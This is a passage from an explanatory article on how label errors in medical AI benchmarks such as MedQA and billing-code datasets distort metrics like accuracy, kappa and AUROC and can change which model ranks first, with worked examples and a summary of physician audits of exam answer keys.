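# Label errors in medical AI test sets and their effect on which model is chosen

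## How medical test sets are labelled and used to choose models

Medical AI models read scans, answer clinical questions, extract findings from patient notes and estimate risks. To compare models, researchers run each one on the same test set, or benchmark, and count how often its output matches the reference label, which is the answer recorded in advance for each item. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their scores on one or more test sets. If a reference label is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, and one that makes the same mistake as the label is marked correct.

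### From a score to a choice

The top models on a leaderboard can have very close scores. A Stanford-led team built the MedHELM leaderboard for health systems, AI developers and researchers. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) ranks nine models on 37 test sets by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a model scored higher. DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini tied at 66%, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had 63%. In an earlier version of the ranking, published as *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) with 35 test sets, o3-mini was two points behind DeepSeek R1.

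Bedi and colleagues report that the best scores on MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions, are about 99%. Its English test portion has 1,273 questions, so a model at 99% misses about 13, and a dozen or so wrong labels could account for nearly all of them. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* notes more generally that scores near the ceiling shrink the differences between leading systems.

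Hospitals use test scores to pick models. *Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms* (Schipper, Belgers and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch teaching hospital that wanted software to read emergency reports and supply data to an appendicitis predictor. The team shortlisted four language models small enough to run on a laptop, tested them on four kinds of finding in 100 labelled reports, and kept the best performer, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B. If errors in those labels had favoured one candidate, the hospital might have installed a different model. Published benchmark scores can also affect the shortlist. In *Automated Esophageal Cancer Staging From Free-Text Radiology Reports*, hospital researchers used them as one criterion for deciding which models to try.

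Developers more often choose between versions of their own model. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) retrained a small model on new cancer guidelines in four question formats. They favoured the format that scored 64.8% on their staging test; the other three scored 61.5% to 62.7%. Researchers also draw broader conclusions from test scores. *Medmarks*, which covers 61 models and 30 test sets, concludes that medically fine-tuned models outperform their generalist equivalents.

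Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* describes interviews with 25 health system executives, 92% of whom said their organizations evaluate outside AI tools before deployment. Some use formal test cases, while others run a limited pilot. The American Medical Association's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025) advises physicians to ask what reference standard a vendor used, such as a biopsy, a lab test or an expert panel, and to be wary of a single headline figure.

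### Where reference labels come from

Exam answer keys are the easiest source of labels, because examiners have already written them. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, built MedQA from real and mock exams that were free online. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022), in *MedMCQA*, gathered about 193,000 questions for Indian postgraduate entrance exams from websites, books and official papers going back to 1991. They removed duplicates, questions with missing options and questions that relied on images or tables, and ran the text through a grammar checker. They don't list any step in which a doctor answered the questions again. So an error in a mock exam's key can pass into MedQA, and MedMCQA can include answers from the 1990s that no longer match medical practice.

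MedQA's US questions originally had five options. To comply with fair use, Jin and colleagues deleted one of the four marked wrong from each question, chosen at random. If the answer key was wrong, the correct answer was probably among those four, and the deletion would then have a one in four chance of removing it and leaving the question with no correct option.

Labelling clinical text by hand takes expert time. In the Dutch project, two lead researchers each checked all 336 emergency reports for 16 signs and symptoms, or more than 5,000 labels per person. The reports are terse and full of abbreviations. *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* (Wei, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a review of 60 studies, lists fatigue, distraction and uneven expertise among the causes of annotators' errors.

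Billing codes cost researchers almost nothing because hospitals produce them anyway. *A retrospective analysis using comorbidity detecting algorithmic software* explains that after a patient goes home, a certified coder reviews the record and assigns diagnosis codes, which determine the hospital's payment. The health system pays for this work, and *Automatic construction of rule-based ICD-9-CM coding systems* (2008) cites an estimate of $25 billion a year in the US for coding and correcting its errors. The same article lists rules that make even correctly assigned codes a poor record of a patient's condition, such as the rules that coders must leave out uncertain diagnoses and must leave out symptoms that a coded diagnosis already explains. Coders also make mistakes, since they work through long documents and choose from more than 70,000 codes. *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted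 ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration* cites agreement between coders as low as 60–80% on complex cases.

Checking ICD codes requires the manual chart review that using them as labels avoids. In *Validating ICD code case definitions for condition case ascertainment in multimorbidity measurement*, reviewers read 920 charts to test the codes for 23 chronic conditions, which is only 40 charts per condition.

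The obvious way to label a medical image is to have a specialist look at it. But specialists are scarce and slow, and some diseases, such as early skin cancers, resemble harmless conditions. Wei and colleagues found studies reporting variability of 5% to 40%, depending on the specialty, between readers or between repeated readings by the same reader. To label a hundred thousand X-rays, researchers have instead used software to find diseases in the radiologists' written reports and attached those diseases to the images as labels. This costs little at any scale, but the software can misread a phrase. Schipper and colleagues note that older text-processing methods do not reliably capture negation, so a report ruling out pneumonia may yield the label "pneumonia". The radiologist may also have left out a finding that had no bearing on the case. Wei and colleagues describe ChestX-ray14, a set of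 112,120 images labelled this way, as widely known to be noisy.

Language models are the newest source of labels. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, used one model to extract the differences between old and new clinical guidelines, a second to verify them, and a model to write 721 exam questions from them. Bedi and colleagues used a jury of three language models to grade free-text answers. The upper-bound cost of grading was $766 to $960 for each model tested, and a full update of their nine-model leaderboard cost about $11,739, including the cost of running the models.

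Labels made with a model's help contain the kinds of errors that models make. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) examines MedCalc-Bench, a test of calculating medical scores from patient notes whose creators used a model to help produce the labels. Its recurring label errors include values misread from the note and wrong logic in combining them into a score. A model under test may also make the same errors as the labelling model and be marked correct for them.

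### Four problems that share the name "noise"

Researchers often put every doubtful label down to "noise". At least four different problems hide under that word, and they call for different repairs.

A label error is a reference label that a competent expert with the same information would reject. For example, if an emergency doctor documents a heart attack but the coder forgets to enter it, the visit goes into the test set as "no heart attack", even though the patient's chart shows one.

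A defective item has no single correct answer, because information is missing or several answers are defensible. For example, if a question asks for a risk score but the patient's note lacks one of the inputs, no number can be the correct label. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* proposes keeping such items and labelling them "not applicable", so that a model earns the point by declining to answer.

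Correct answers in a test's key can become outdated when clinical guidelines change. Huang and colleagues give the example of invasive thyroid cancer that surgeons cannot remove. Whole-body imaging with radioactive iodine used to be routine, but current US guidelines put immediate radiotherapy or drug treatment first. A key from a few years ago would mark the current answer wrong. In their own tests, retraining a model in their preferred format raised its accuracy on current lung cancer questions from 44.8% to 58.4%, but lowered it from 32.7% to 23.2% on an older lung cancer test with a largely outdated key. On that older test, the original model beat all four retrained versions. An outdated key would produce a reversal in this direction, but it may not explain all of it because the two tests use different questions. Whether an outdated answer counts as a label error depends on the question,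 since one that specifies the 2018 guideline can keep its 2018 answer.

Annotator disagreement occurs when experts give different labels to the same item, which can happen without anyone making a mistake. For example, two doctors read that a patient's pain began across the abdomen and settled low on the right. One selects "right lower quadrant", while the other selects both that and "diffuse". If the test set stores only the first doctor's answer, a model that gives the second doctor's answer will be marked wrong.

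### The measures, on one table of counts

In *Validating Acute Coronary Syndrome ICD Codes as Training Labels for Clinical AI*, Amponsah, Bunney and colleagues (2026) compared billing codes for acute coronary syndrome (ACS), which covers heart attacks and closely related emergencies, with patients' charts in 619,599 emergency visits. They used the treating team's documented diagnosis as the reference and evaluated the billing code against it, as if the code were a model's output. They reported 1,647 false positives and 257 false negatives. The numbers of true positives and true negatives can be calculated from their published rates to within about ten visits.

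| | Chart: ACS | Chart: no ACS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Code: ACS** | 4,320 | 1,647 | 5,967 |
| **Code: no ACS** | 257 | 613,375 | 613,632 |
| **Total** | 4,577 | 615,022 | 619,599 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that the code flags, 4,320 of 4,577, or 94.4%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, 613,375 of 615,022, or 99.7%. Precision is the share of flagged visits that really were ACS, 4,320 of 5,967, or 72.4%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.724 × 0.944 / (0.724 + 0.944), or 0.82. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two, so a model cannot get a high F1 by flagging everyone.

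Plain accuracy is nearly useless here. Code and chart agree on 99.7% of visits, but a coder who never entered ACS at all would agree with the charts on 99.3%. Kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if code and chart were unrelated and each kept its own frequency of ACS:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The code indicates ACS in 0.96% of visits and the chart in 0.74%. If the two were independent, both would indicate ACS in 0.0096 × 0.0074 of visits and neither would in 0.9904 × 0.9926, for an expected agreement of 0.9831. The observed agreement is 0.9969, so kappa is (0.9969 − 0.9831) / (1 − 0.9831), or about 0.82. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the coder who never enters ACS.

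AUROC applies to models that output a probability instead of a yes or no. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The Dutch appendicitis predictor reached an AUROC of 0.911 when Qwen supplied the findings from the reports, and 0.917 and 0.924 when each of two emergency physicians did.

Test sets that rely on billing codes reverse the roles in this table, using the code as the reference label and scoring the model's answer against it. A model that reproduced the charted diagnosis in all 619,599 visits would have a sensitivity of 72.4% against the codes, because 1,647 of the 5,967 visits coded as cases were not cases. Although only 0.31% of all the labels are wrong, more than a quarter of the positive labels are.

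### Why agreement does not make a label right

Kappa stays at 0.82 if the two annotators swap places in the table. The formula doesn't treat either annotator's labels as the truth, so two annotators who make the same mistakes score as well as two who make none. Annotators may make the same mistakes because they have often trained in the same way, followed the same instructions and read the same incomplete note. For example, a biopsy can find cancer even when three radiologists agree that a scan is clear.

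Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, corrected ordinary image and text test sets by showing each suspect label to five online workers. They found that a correction was sometimes wrong even when all five workers agreed on it. They judged such cases rare, but the images were photographs of everyday objects, which a layperson can usually label correctly.

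In the Dutch hospital data, the two lead researchers agreed closely with each other, at 0.93 for yes-or-no findings on a chance-corrected scale much like kappa, and their labels became the reference. The two emergency physicians were 96.1% and 95.1% accurate against this reference. Every difference from it counts as a physician's error, but some may have been the researchers' errors, and their high agreement does not show which.

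Low agreement between raters is also a poor guide to whether labels are correct. In the MedHELM study, clinicians rating the same answers reached an average agreement of 0.43, while a jury of language models reached 0.47 with the clinicians. The team took this as support for using the jury. The result is fair evidence that the jury agrees with clinicians about as well as they agree with one another, but weak evidence that the jury's marks are correct. It also rests on only 56 answers, and the 95% interval in Bedi and colleagues' version runs from 0.10 to 0.69.

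### Wrong labels in training and in testing

Most research on label noise concerns training data, the examples from which a model learns. Many correct training labels can outweigh a wrong one, and Northcutt and colleagues cite a line of work that finds deep learning fairly robust to such errors. An error in a test label does not change the model but does change its measured performance, and more training data cannot correct this. Northcutt and colleagues therefore distinguish a model's original accuracy, measured against the published labels, from its corrected accuracy, measured after people have fixed or removed the labels they found to be wrong.

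The same labels can be good enough for training a model but poor for testing one. Amponsah and colleagues judge ACS codes suitable for training a screening model, where missing a heart attack is worse than a false alarm. Most of the codes' false positives (80.3%) were patients whose doctors had suspected ACS and later ruled it out, and a screening tool that learns to flag such patients does little harm. If the same codes were used in a test set, a model that agreed with the doctors' final diagnosis for these patients would be marked wrong.

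Label errors in training and test data can also compound. Developers commonly split one pool of labelled items at random into a training part and a test part, as Jin and colleagues did with MedQA, so the labellers' habits appear in both. A model can then learn a systematic mistake in training and have it marked correct in the test. In an extreme case from outside medicine, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a benchmark of scanned documents, found that about 10.5% of the labels are wrong, yet the best published score is 98.8%. A model can reach that score only by reproducing most of the wrong labels.

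## Mathematical analysis of when label errors reorder models

Whether wrong labels in a test set change the order of two models depends more on where the errors fall than on how many there are. Errors scattered at random narrow the gap between the models but leave the better one ahead on average. Errors that fall mostly on one kind of patient, or that match one model's own mistakes, can make the worse model score higher.

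### Errors scattered at random

Suppose that each item has K possible answers and that a share e of the reference labels is wrong. Under uniform noise, every item is equally likely to have a wrong label, and a wrong label is equally likely to fall on any of the K − 1 wrong answers. A model with true accuracy a can then match the label in two ways. Either both are right, which happens on (1 − e)a of the items, or both are wrong and happen to coincide, which happens on e(1 − a)/(K − 1) of them. Together:

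recorded accuracy = (1 − e)a + e(1 − a)/(K − 1)

On a four-option exam with 10% of its key wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 90% would score 81.3% on average, and a model at 88% would score 79.6%. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.73. Subtracting one model's formula from the other's gives the general rule:

recorded gap = true gap × (1 − eK/(K − 1))

The multiplier is positive when e is below (K − 1)/K, which is 75% for four options and 50% for two, so below that rate the better model keeps the higher expected score. Uniform noise shrinks the gap between each model's expected score and 1/K, the expected score from random guessing, by the same proportion.

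When there are two possible answers, the multiplier is 1 − 2e. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, derive it as 2q − 1, where q is the probability that a label is correct. Haddad (2022), in *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise*, finds the same multiplier for software that ranks search results, but adds that there is no guarantee if the error rate varies freely between queries.

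The same problem can arise in a medical test set pooled from several specialties. Suppose half of a yes-or-no test set is cardiology, with 30% of its labels wrong, and half is dermatology, with none wrong. A model that leads its rival by 4 points in cardiology and trails by 2 in dermatology is 1 point better overall. But the wrong labels shrink its measured cardiology lead to 1.6 points and leave its dermatology deficit at 2, so it scores 0.2 points lower overall.

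A narrower gap also takes more items to detect. If two models' marks differ on a share d of the items and the gap between them is g, a test needs about 7.85(d − g²)/g² items for an 80% chance of finding the gap significant at the usual 5% level. If the better model alone is right on 6% of the items in a yes-or-no test and the worse model alone on 4%, the test needs about 1,950 items with perfect labels. With 10% of labels wrong, the gap falls from 2 points to 1.6 while d stays at 10%, so the test needs about 3,060 items, or 56% more. A four-option exam with the same error rate needs only about 2,430, because some wrong labels fall on an option that neither model chose. Both models are then marked wrong on those items, which no longer count toward d. MedQA's 1,273 test questions would be too few for an 80% chance of detecting this 2-point gap, even with perfect labels.

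Dorner and Hardt proved that when a test is used to choose between two models on yes-or-no questions, it is usually better to spend the labeling budget on single labels for more items than on a majority answer from several experts per item. If three annotators are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority answer is right 97.2% of the time. That raises the multiplier from 0.8 to 0.944, which helps about as much as having 1.4 times as many items, but the same budget spent on single labels buys three times as many. The proof covers large budgets, and a numerical search over nearly five billion combinations of settings found no exception among smaller ones.

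The result assumes that unlabelled items are easy to get, which is hardly true of patients with a rare disease, and that the label errors don't favour the worse model. It is also about picking the better model, so a hospital that needs to know how accurate a model is may still want the cleaner labels.

Setting a to 1 in the formula gives a perfect model's score, 1 − e. The model loses a mark on every wrong label, so with 10% of labels wrong it scores 90%. This holds for any number of options and any pattern of errors. A model that scores higher than 1 − e, like the best one on the scanned-document benchmark RVL-CDIP, must have matched some wrong labels. A model that scores 99% on MedQA must also have matched some if more than 1% of the answer key is wrong.

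### How many labels it takes to change the winner

Those formulas describe averages over many possible test sets. A simpler bound, which needs no assumption about the noise, applies to one published list of items. If model A leads model B by a share g of N items, the lead is gN items. Changing one label can alter the lead by at most two, which happens when the label changes from A's answer to B's, so that A loses a mark and B gains one. The lead changes by at most one if the old or new label is an answer that neither model gave, and not at all if both models gave the same answer. A reversal therefore takes more than gN/2 changed labels on items that the two models answered differently.

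On Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), a public leaderboard, OpenAI's o1 ranks first with 96.52% and GPT 5.1 second with 96.38%. If these scores came from the 1,273 questions in the standard test set, the 0.14-point difference would be about 1.8 questions, and changing a single label could swap their ranks.

The leaderboard uses a different set. Vals AI drew 2,000 MedQA questions at random and also tested models on altered versions in which GPT-4o had inserted racial stereotypes about the patient. On 2,000 questions, a gap of 0.14 points is 2.8 questions, so a reversal takes at least two changed labels. No whole number of correct answers out of 2,000 gives 96.52%, so the published figure must combine several runs or versions, and Vals AI doesn't explain how. If it is an average over the plain and altered versions, the minimum is still two, because every version of a question has the same key and a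 wrong key affects them all. The top nine models are within half a point, or 10 questions, so changing six labels could put the ninth above the first. Vals AI stopped running the test on new models in April 2026 because scores had bunched up near the top.

A lead that two labels can reverse was probably never meaningful, because a different draw of 2,000 questions could reverse it too. Each of the two leading models misses about 70 questions. Suppose that on 40 questions, one model is right and the other is wrong. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to be right on any of the 40, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3 questions. The actual lead of 2.8 questions is less than half of that. For the lead to be statistically significant, one model would have to be right on at least 27 of the 40.

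At least eight labels would have to change to reverse that 14-question lead. A uniform error rate of 5% would put only about two wrong labels among the 40 items, and they wouldn't all favour the same model. So a lead too large to be explained by sampling error is also fairly safe from uniform label errors.

However, wrong labels are unlikely to be spread so thinly among strong models' discordant items. If 2% of the 2,000 labels are wrong, a model that knows the right answers will be marked wrong on most of those 40 questions, which could then make up more than half of its 70 misses. When only one of two such models misses a mislabelled question, the other gets the mark for matching the wrong key. A larger test set reduces sampling error, but this bias remains if the new questions' keys come from the same source.

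### Missed diagnoses and the wrong winner

Errors in medical records are often lopsided, since a missed diagnosis may be much more common than a false one. Noise is called class-dependent when the error rate depends on the true answer, as it does here. Class-dependent noise can reverse the order of two models even when the errors are unrelated to either model.

A hypothetical test set contains 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. Model A has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 93%, so it correctly classifies 90 ill patients and 837 healthy ones, for an accuracy of 92.7%. Model B has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 96%, so it correctly classifies 60 ill patients and 864 healthy ones, for an accuracy of 92.4%. Model A is slightly more accurate, and it misses 10 ill patients while Model B misses 40.

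Now suppose that 30 of the 100 ill patients go into the test set as healthy, and that both models flag them at the same rate as other ill patients. The counts of matches with the labels become:

| Patients whose label the model matches | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, labelled ill, flagged | 63 | 42 |
| Ill, labelled healthy, not flagged | 3 | 12 |
| Healthy, labelled healthy, not flagged | 837 | 864 |
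| **Total of 1,000** | **903** | **918** |

Measured accuracy is now 90.3% for A and 91.8% for B, so B ranks above A. A correctly flags 27 of the 30 mislabelled patients, but each of these counts as an error. B flags only 18, and the 12 it misses count as correct.

Five errors, far fewer than 30, are enough to erase A's expected lead of three patients if all five are ill patients labelled healthy. For each such error, A loses 0.9 marks on average and gains 0.1, a net loss of 0.8, while B loses 0.6 and gains 0.4, a net loss of 0.2. Each error therefore cuts A's lead by 0.6 on average, and five cut it by three. The expected result is a tie at 92.3%, with only 0.5% of the labels wrong.

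Uniform noise affects A's lead much less. If the same 30 errors were spread at random across the 1,000 patients, the multiplier would be 0.94 and A would keep an expected lead of 2.8 patients.

In general, each case that the labels miss changes a model's expected score by 1 − 2 × sensitivity, so the more sensitive model always loses more. False diagnoses in the labels lower the more specific model's score more, and when most patients are healthy, even a low rate of false diagnoses produces many of them. Northcutt and colleagues also saw rankings change in image tests with real label errors. They warn that where such errors are common, a developer who relies on the published labels is more likely to pick a model that isn't the best.

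### A theorem about the perfect model

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved a theorem that may seem to rule out this example. They assume that the candidates include a perfect classifier, that a label's chance of being wrong depends only on the item's true class, and that for every class the correct label is more common than any single wrong one. Under these assumptions, the perfect classifier has the highest expected accuracy on the noisy labels, 1 − ε, where ε is the overall error rate. As a model's expected accuracy on those labels approaches this maximum, its true accuracy approaches 100%.

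The labels of the 1,000 patients meet the theorem's conditions, because 70% of ill patients and all healthy patients are labeled correctly. A perfect model would score 97% against these noisy labels, more than A or B. But neither A nor B is perfect, and the theorem does not determine how two imperfect models rank.

Chen and colleagues also give a bound on how far a model can be from perfect:

1 − true accuracy ≤ (ceiling − recorded accuracy) / m

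Here m is the smallest margin, over all classes, between the probability of the correct label and that of any wrong one. In the example, m is 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. Model A's error rate is at most (0.970 − 0.903)/0.4, or 0.1675, so its true accuracy is at least 83.25%. The same calculation gives at least 87% for model B. Both bounds hold, since the models' true accuracies are 92.7% and 92.4%, but B has the higher bound even though it is less accurate. The bound is useful only when a model's score is close to the ceiling. A model that scored 96.8% would have to be at least 99.5% accurate.

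*Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) states that the ordinary error rate (1 minus accuracy) is no longer robust once the chance of a wrong label depends on the class. This is compatible with the result from Chen and colleagues because they assume that a perfect classifier is available. Without one, the candidate with the highest accuracy on the noisy labels may not be the best.

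Chen and colleagues also claim that a validation set, the held-out data used to choose between versions of a model, is reliable for that purpose even when its labels are noisy. Their experiments support this in some settings. They trained an image classifier on everyday photographs after reassigning 40% of the labels at random. The final version was 74.2% accurate on clean test images, while the version that scored best on noisy validation labels was 90.1% accurate. On a million clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors, choosing a version by noisy labels gave 69.12% accuracy and choosing by clean labels gave 68.99%.

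These are good reasons to use noisy labels to decide when to stop training, but weaker reasons to trust a ranking of finished medical models. The versions of the photograph network differed by up to 16 points on a test with ten equally common classes, whereas medical models often differ by a point or less on a disease that few patients have. The team also calculates that with 1,000 validation items, there is a 99% probability that the measured score will overstate the expected score by no more than 4.8 points. Both scores measure agreement with the noisy labels, and 4.8 points is several times the gap between A and B.

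### Why the order by AUROC survives

Class-dependent noise affects AUROC quite differently. Let α be the share of patients labelled ill who are really healthy, and β the share of patients labelled healthy who are really ill. To compute the recorded AUROC, pick one patient at random from each labelled group and ask how often the model gives the one labelled ill the higher risk. There are four possibilities:

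| Patient labelled ill | Patient labelled healthy | How often | Chance that the model agrees with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | Healthy | (1 − α)(1 − β) | AUROC |
| Ill | Ill | (1 − α)β | 1/2 |
| Healthy | Healthy | α(1 − β) | 1/2 |
| Healthy | Ill | αβ | 1 − AUROC |

The two middle rows are coin tosses because both patients have the same true status, and the labels have no further connection with the model's output. Multiplying across and adding up the rows gives a straight line:

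recorded AUROC = (1 − α − β) × true AUROC + (α + β)/2

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved this relation in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. The two constants are the same for every model on the test set, so when α + β is below 1, the model with the higher true AUROC also has the higher expected recorded AUROC.

If the labels miss 30 of the 100 cases, α is 0 and β is 30/930, or about 0.032. A model with a true AUROC of 0.900 would score 0.887, and one with a true AUROC of 0.880 would score 0.868, so the gap between them would shrink only from 0.020 to about 0.019.

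False diagnoses can do more damage because true cases are few. In the emergency data of Amponsah and colleagues, more than a quarter of the positive codes were wrong, so α is 0.276 and β is almost 0. If those errors were unrelated to a model's output, the multiplier would be 0.72. A perfect model would have a measured AUROC of only 0.86, and a gap of 2 points between models would shrink to about 1.4. The models would stay in the same order, but detecting the gap would take roughly twice as many patients.

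Menon and colleagues proved the same relation for balanced error, the average of the error rates among ill and healthy patients. Balanced accuracy (1 minus balanced error) therefore keeps its expected order too. In the example, balanced accuracy is 91.5% for A and 78.0% for B with the true labels, and 90.2% and 77.1% with the recorded labels. They also proved that balanced error is the only weighted sum of the two error rates that has this property for every pattern of class-dependent noise. Plain accuracy weights the two error rates very unequally when the disease is rare, which is why B could overtake A.

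F1 is not a weighted sum of the two error rates and has no such guarantee, though in this example its ranking of the models is more robust to label errors than accuracy's. A's F1 falls from 0.71 to 0.57 and B's from 0.61 to 0.51. B would score higher than A only if the labels missed more than 82% of the cases.

Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, derived the straight line in another way and found that it holds for symmetric penalties, for which the penalties for an output and its opposite always add up to the same constant. AUROC meets this condition because it only counts right and wrong rankings. The logistic loss, a common penalty for confident mistakes, does not, and it introduces extra terms that differ from model to model. Haddad gives an extreme case in which a perfect model is so confident that a few wrong labels add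 more to its penalty than a random but cautious model gets for all its answers. A leaderboard that scores models' probabilities with the logistic loss can therefore rank them in the wrong order even under uniform noise.

The analysis so far assumes that label errors depend only on whether a patient is ill. Real errors also depend on the patient, since a textbook heart attack is harder to miss than an unusual one. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) shows that AUROC can still be trusted for one class of such noise, in which the error rates depend on how likely the patient is to be ill. The paper gives no general guarantee for balanced error.

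### Errors that a model shares with its labels

The most dangerous errors are model-correlated, meaning that they coincide with the mistakes of a particular model. Dorner and Hardt work out the condition under which they reverse an order. On a yes-or-no test, let d₁ be the share of items that only the better model gets right, and q₁ the share of those items with correct labels. Let d₂ and q₂ be the same quantities for the items that only the worse model gets right. Then:

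expected recorded lead of the better model = (2q₁ − 1)d₁ − (2q₂ − 1)d₂

In the earlier example, only the better model is right on 6% of items, and only the worse model is right on 4%. If 90% of the labels are correct in both groups, the better model's 2-point lead shrinks to 1.6. If 80% are correct in the first group and 95% in the second, the lead is 0.6 × 6 − 0.9 × 4 = 0. On a test of 1,000 items, 14 wrong labels produce this tie, 12 in the first group and 2 in the second. One more error in the first group puts the worse model ahead.

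The better model is still expected to score higher whenever q₁ is at least as high as q₂. Dorner and Hardt assume that this usually holds. They argue that the questions the better model gets wrong tend to be hard, and annotators make more mistakes on hard questions, so the labels should be less accurate where only the worse model is right. Their main counterexample is a worse model that has trained on part of the test set and learned its label errors.

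The argument is convincing when annotators err only because an item is difficult. It is less convincing in medical testing, where a model may be related to the language model that helped write the labels, or may have trained on billing codes from the same hospital. In both cases, q₁ can easily be lower than q₂.

The example with 1,000 patients shows how much difference this makes. The two models and the 30 missed cases stay the same, but now all 30 are among the 40 ill patients that B fails to flag. Perhaps they had unusual symptoms, and both their doctors and B missed them. A still flags 27 of the 30.

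| Labels | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | AUROC, A | AUROC, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 92.7% | 92.4% | 0.915 | 0.780 |
| 30 cases missed, unrelated to either model | 90.3% | 91.8% | 0.902 | 0.771 |
| 30 cases missed, all overlooked by B | 90.3% | 95.4% | 0.902 | 0.909 |

For a model that answers only yes or no, AUROC equals balanced accuracy, so the last two columns cover both. B's recorded AUROC rises from 0.771 to 0.909 and passes A's, although the models, the patients and the number of wrong labels are the same. The straight-line relation fails because the ill patients labelled healthy are no longer like those labelled ill. B flags 60 of the 70 labelled ill and none of the 30 labelled healthy. Accuracy is no more reliable, because B now leads on it by more than 5 points.

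Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, describe the same danger in tests of whether language models can tell which of their own answers are wrong. They credit Santilli and colleagues (2025) with showing that errors in the correctness labels can systematically distort AUROC rankings when the errors share a bias with the confidence scores being tested. Amit and colleagues avoided the problem by using tasks such as matrix multiplication, for which a program can compute the right answer. Some medical risk scores can also be computed once the inputs are known, but most clinical questions can't be answered this way.

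Statisticians who evaluate diagnostic tests have long known about this problem, which they call an imperfect reference standard. *Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of brain tumours. A biopsy is more definitive but carries risks, so doctors may judge a new test against magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which is sometimes wrong. The patients classified as ill by MRI and those classified as healthy are then both mixtures of ill and healthy people.

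Sun, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-based Nonparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve Analysis*, start from the same mixtures and note that treating the reference as the truth makes a test look worse than it is. This agrees with the straight line for AUROC, which can also be run backwards. If α and β are known, then

true AUROC = (recorded AUROC − (α + β)/2) / (1 − α − β)

and the recorded 0.887 in the earlier example becomes 0.900 again. Sun and colleagues developed a more elaborate correction that recovers the whole curve of sensitivity against false alarms, and they applied it to data from a malaria study.

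Such corrections require that the error rates of the reference are known, for instance from a separate validation study, and that the test and the reference err independently given the patient's true status. Chang and colleagues make the same assumptions. Independence is plausible for a blood test judged against MRI, because the two are likely to fail for different reasons, but much less plausible for an AI model that reads the same MRI scans that supplied the reference. The model and the reference will both miss a tumour that doesn't show up on the scan, and the comparison will count this as a correct answer. The model then looks better than it is, as B does in the last row of the table, and a correction that assumes independence would raise its score even further.

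Sun and colleagues cite a proof that without either condition, the recorded data cannot determine the true curves. Adding more patients with the same kind of label doesn't help. Someone has to establish the truth for some patients another way, such as by a biopsy or a fresh review of the chart. To compare the accuracy of two models, it is enough to check the items on which their answers differ (100 out of 1,000 in the example with 6% and 4%).

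## Audits of medical exam questions

Doctors who audit medical exam questions disagree about many of the answers, so the reported error rate depends on which questions they check and how they combine their votes. Exam questions should still be among the easiest test items to audit, because a doctor can answer them again and compare the answers with the key.

### How often doctors reject the key

In *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, Saab, Tu and colleagues at Google (2024) had 18 US primary care physicians relabel the whole MedQA test set to see how far its errors affected the score of Med-Gemini, a family of medical models. They collected at least three independent ratings for each of the 1,273 questions. A physician took 255 seconds per question on average, so the relabeling took at least 270 hours in total.

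Each physician first answered the question without seeing the answer key and could pick one option, several or none. The physician also noted whether the question referred to missing information, such as a figure or a lab result, and whether having it might change the answer. Saab and colleagues withheld the key during this step because it could bias the physician's judgement about whether information was missing. The physician then saw the key and could revise the answer. Saab and colleagues counted a label error if the revised answer still left out the keyed option, and they called a question ambiguous if the revised answer included more than one option.

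For each question, the team drew three ratings at random and counted them as votes, repeating this 1,000 times, rather than having someone adjudicate disagreements. When the votes had to be unanimous, an average of 3.8% of questions were flagged for missing information, 2.9% for label errors and 0.7% for ambiguity. Excluding the questions with missing information or label errors raised Med-Gemini's accuracy from 91.1% to 91.8%. Excluding those flagged by a majority raised it to 92.9% but discarded up to 20.9% of the questions.

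The majority vote discards so many questions partly because the team drew committees in a way that let the same rating fill more than one of the three seats. If a question has exactly three ratings and one physician rejects the answer key, that rating fills at least two seats in 7 of every 27 draws, so a majority vote removes the question about a quarter of the time. If removal requires a unanimous vote, a single objection removes the question in only 1 of 27 draws.

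Physicians often rejected an answer key that a colleague accepted. An individual physician's verdict on the key matched the unanimous vote 87.6% of the time, and most of the mismatches must be disagreements of this kind. A single reviewer would therefore have reported an error rate closer to 15% than to 2.9%.

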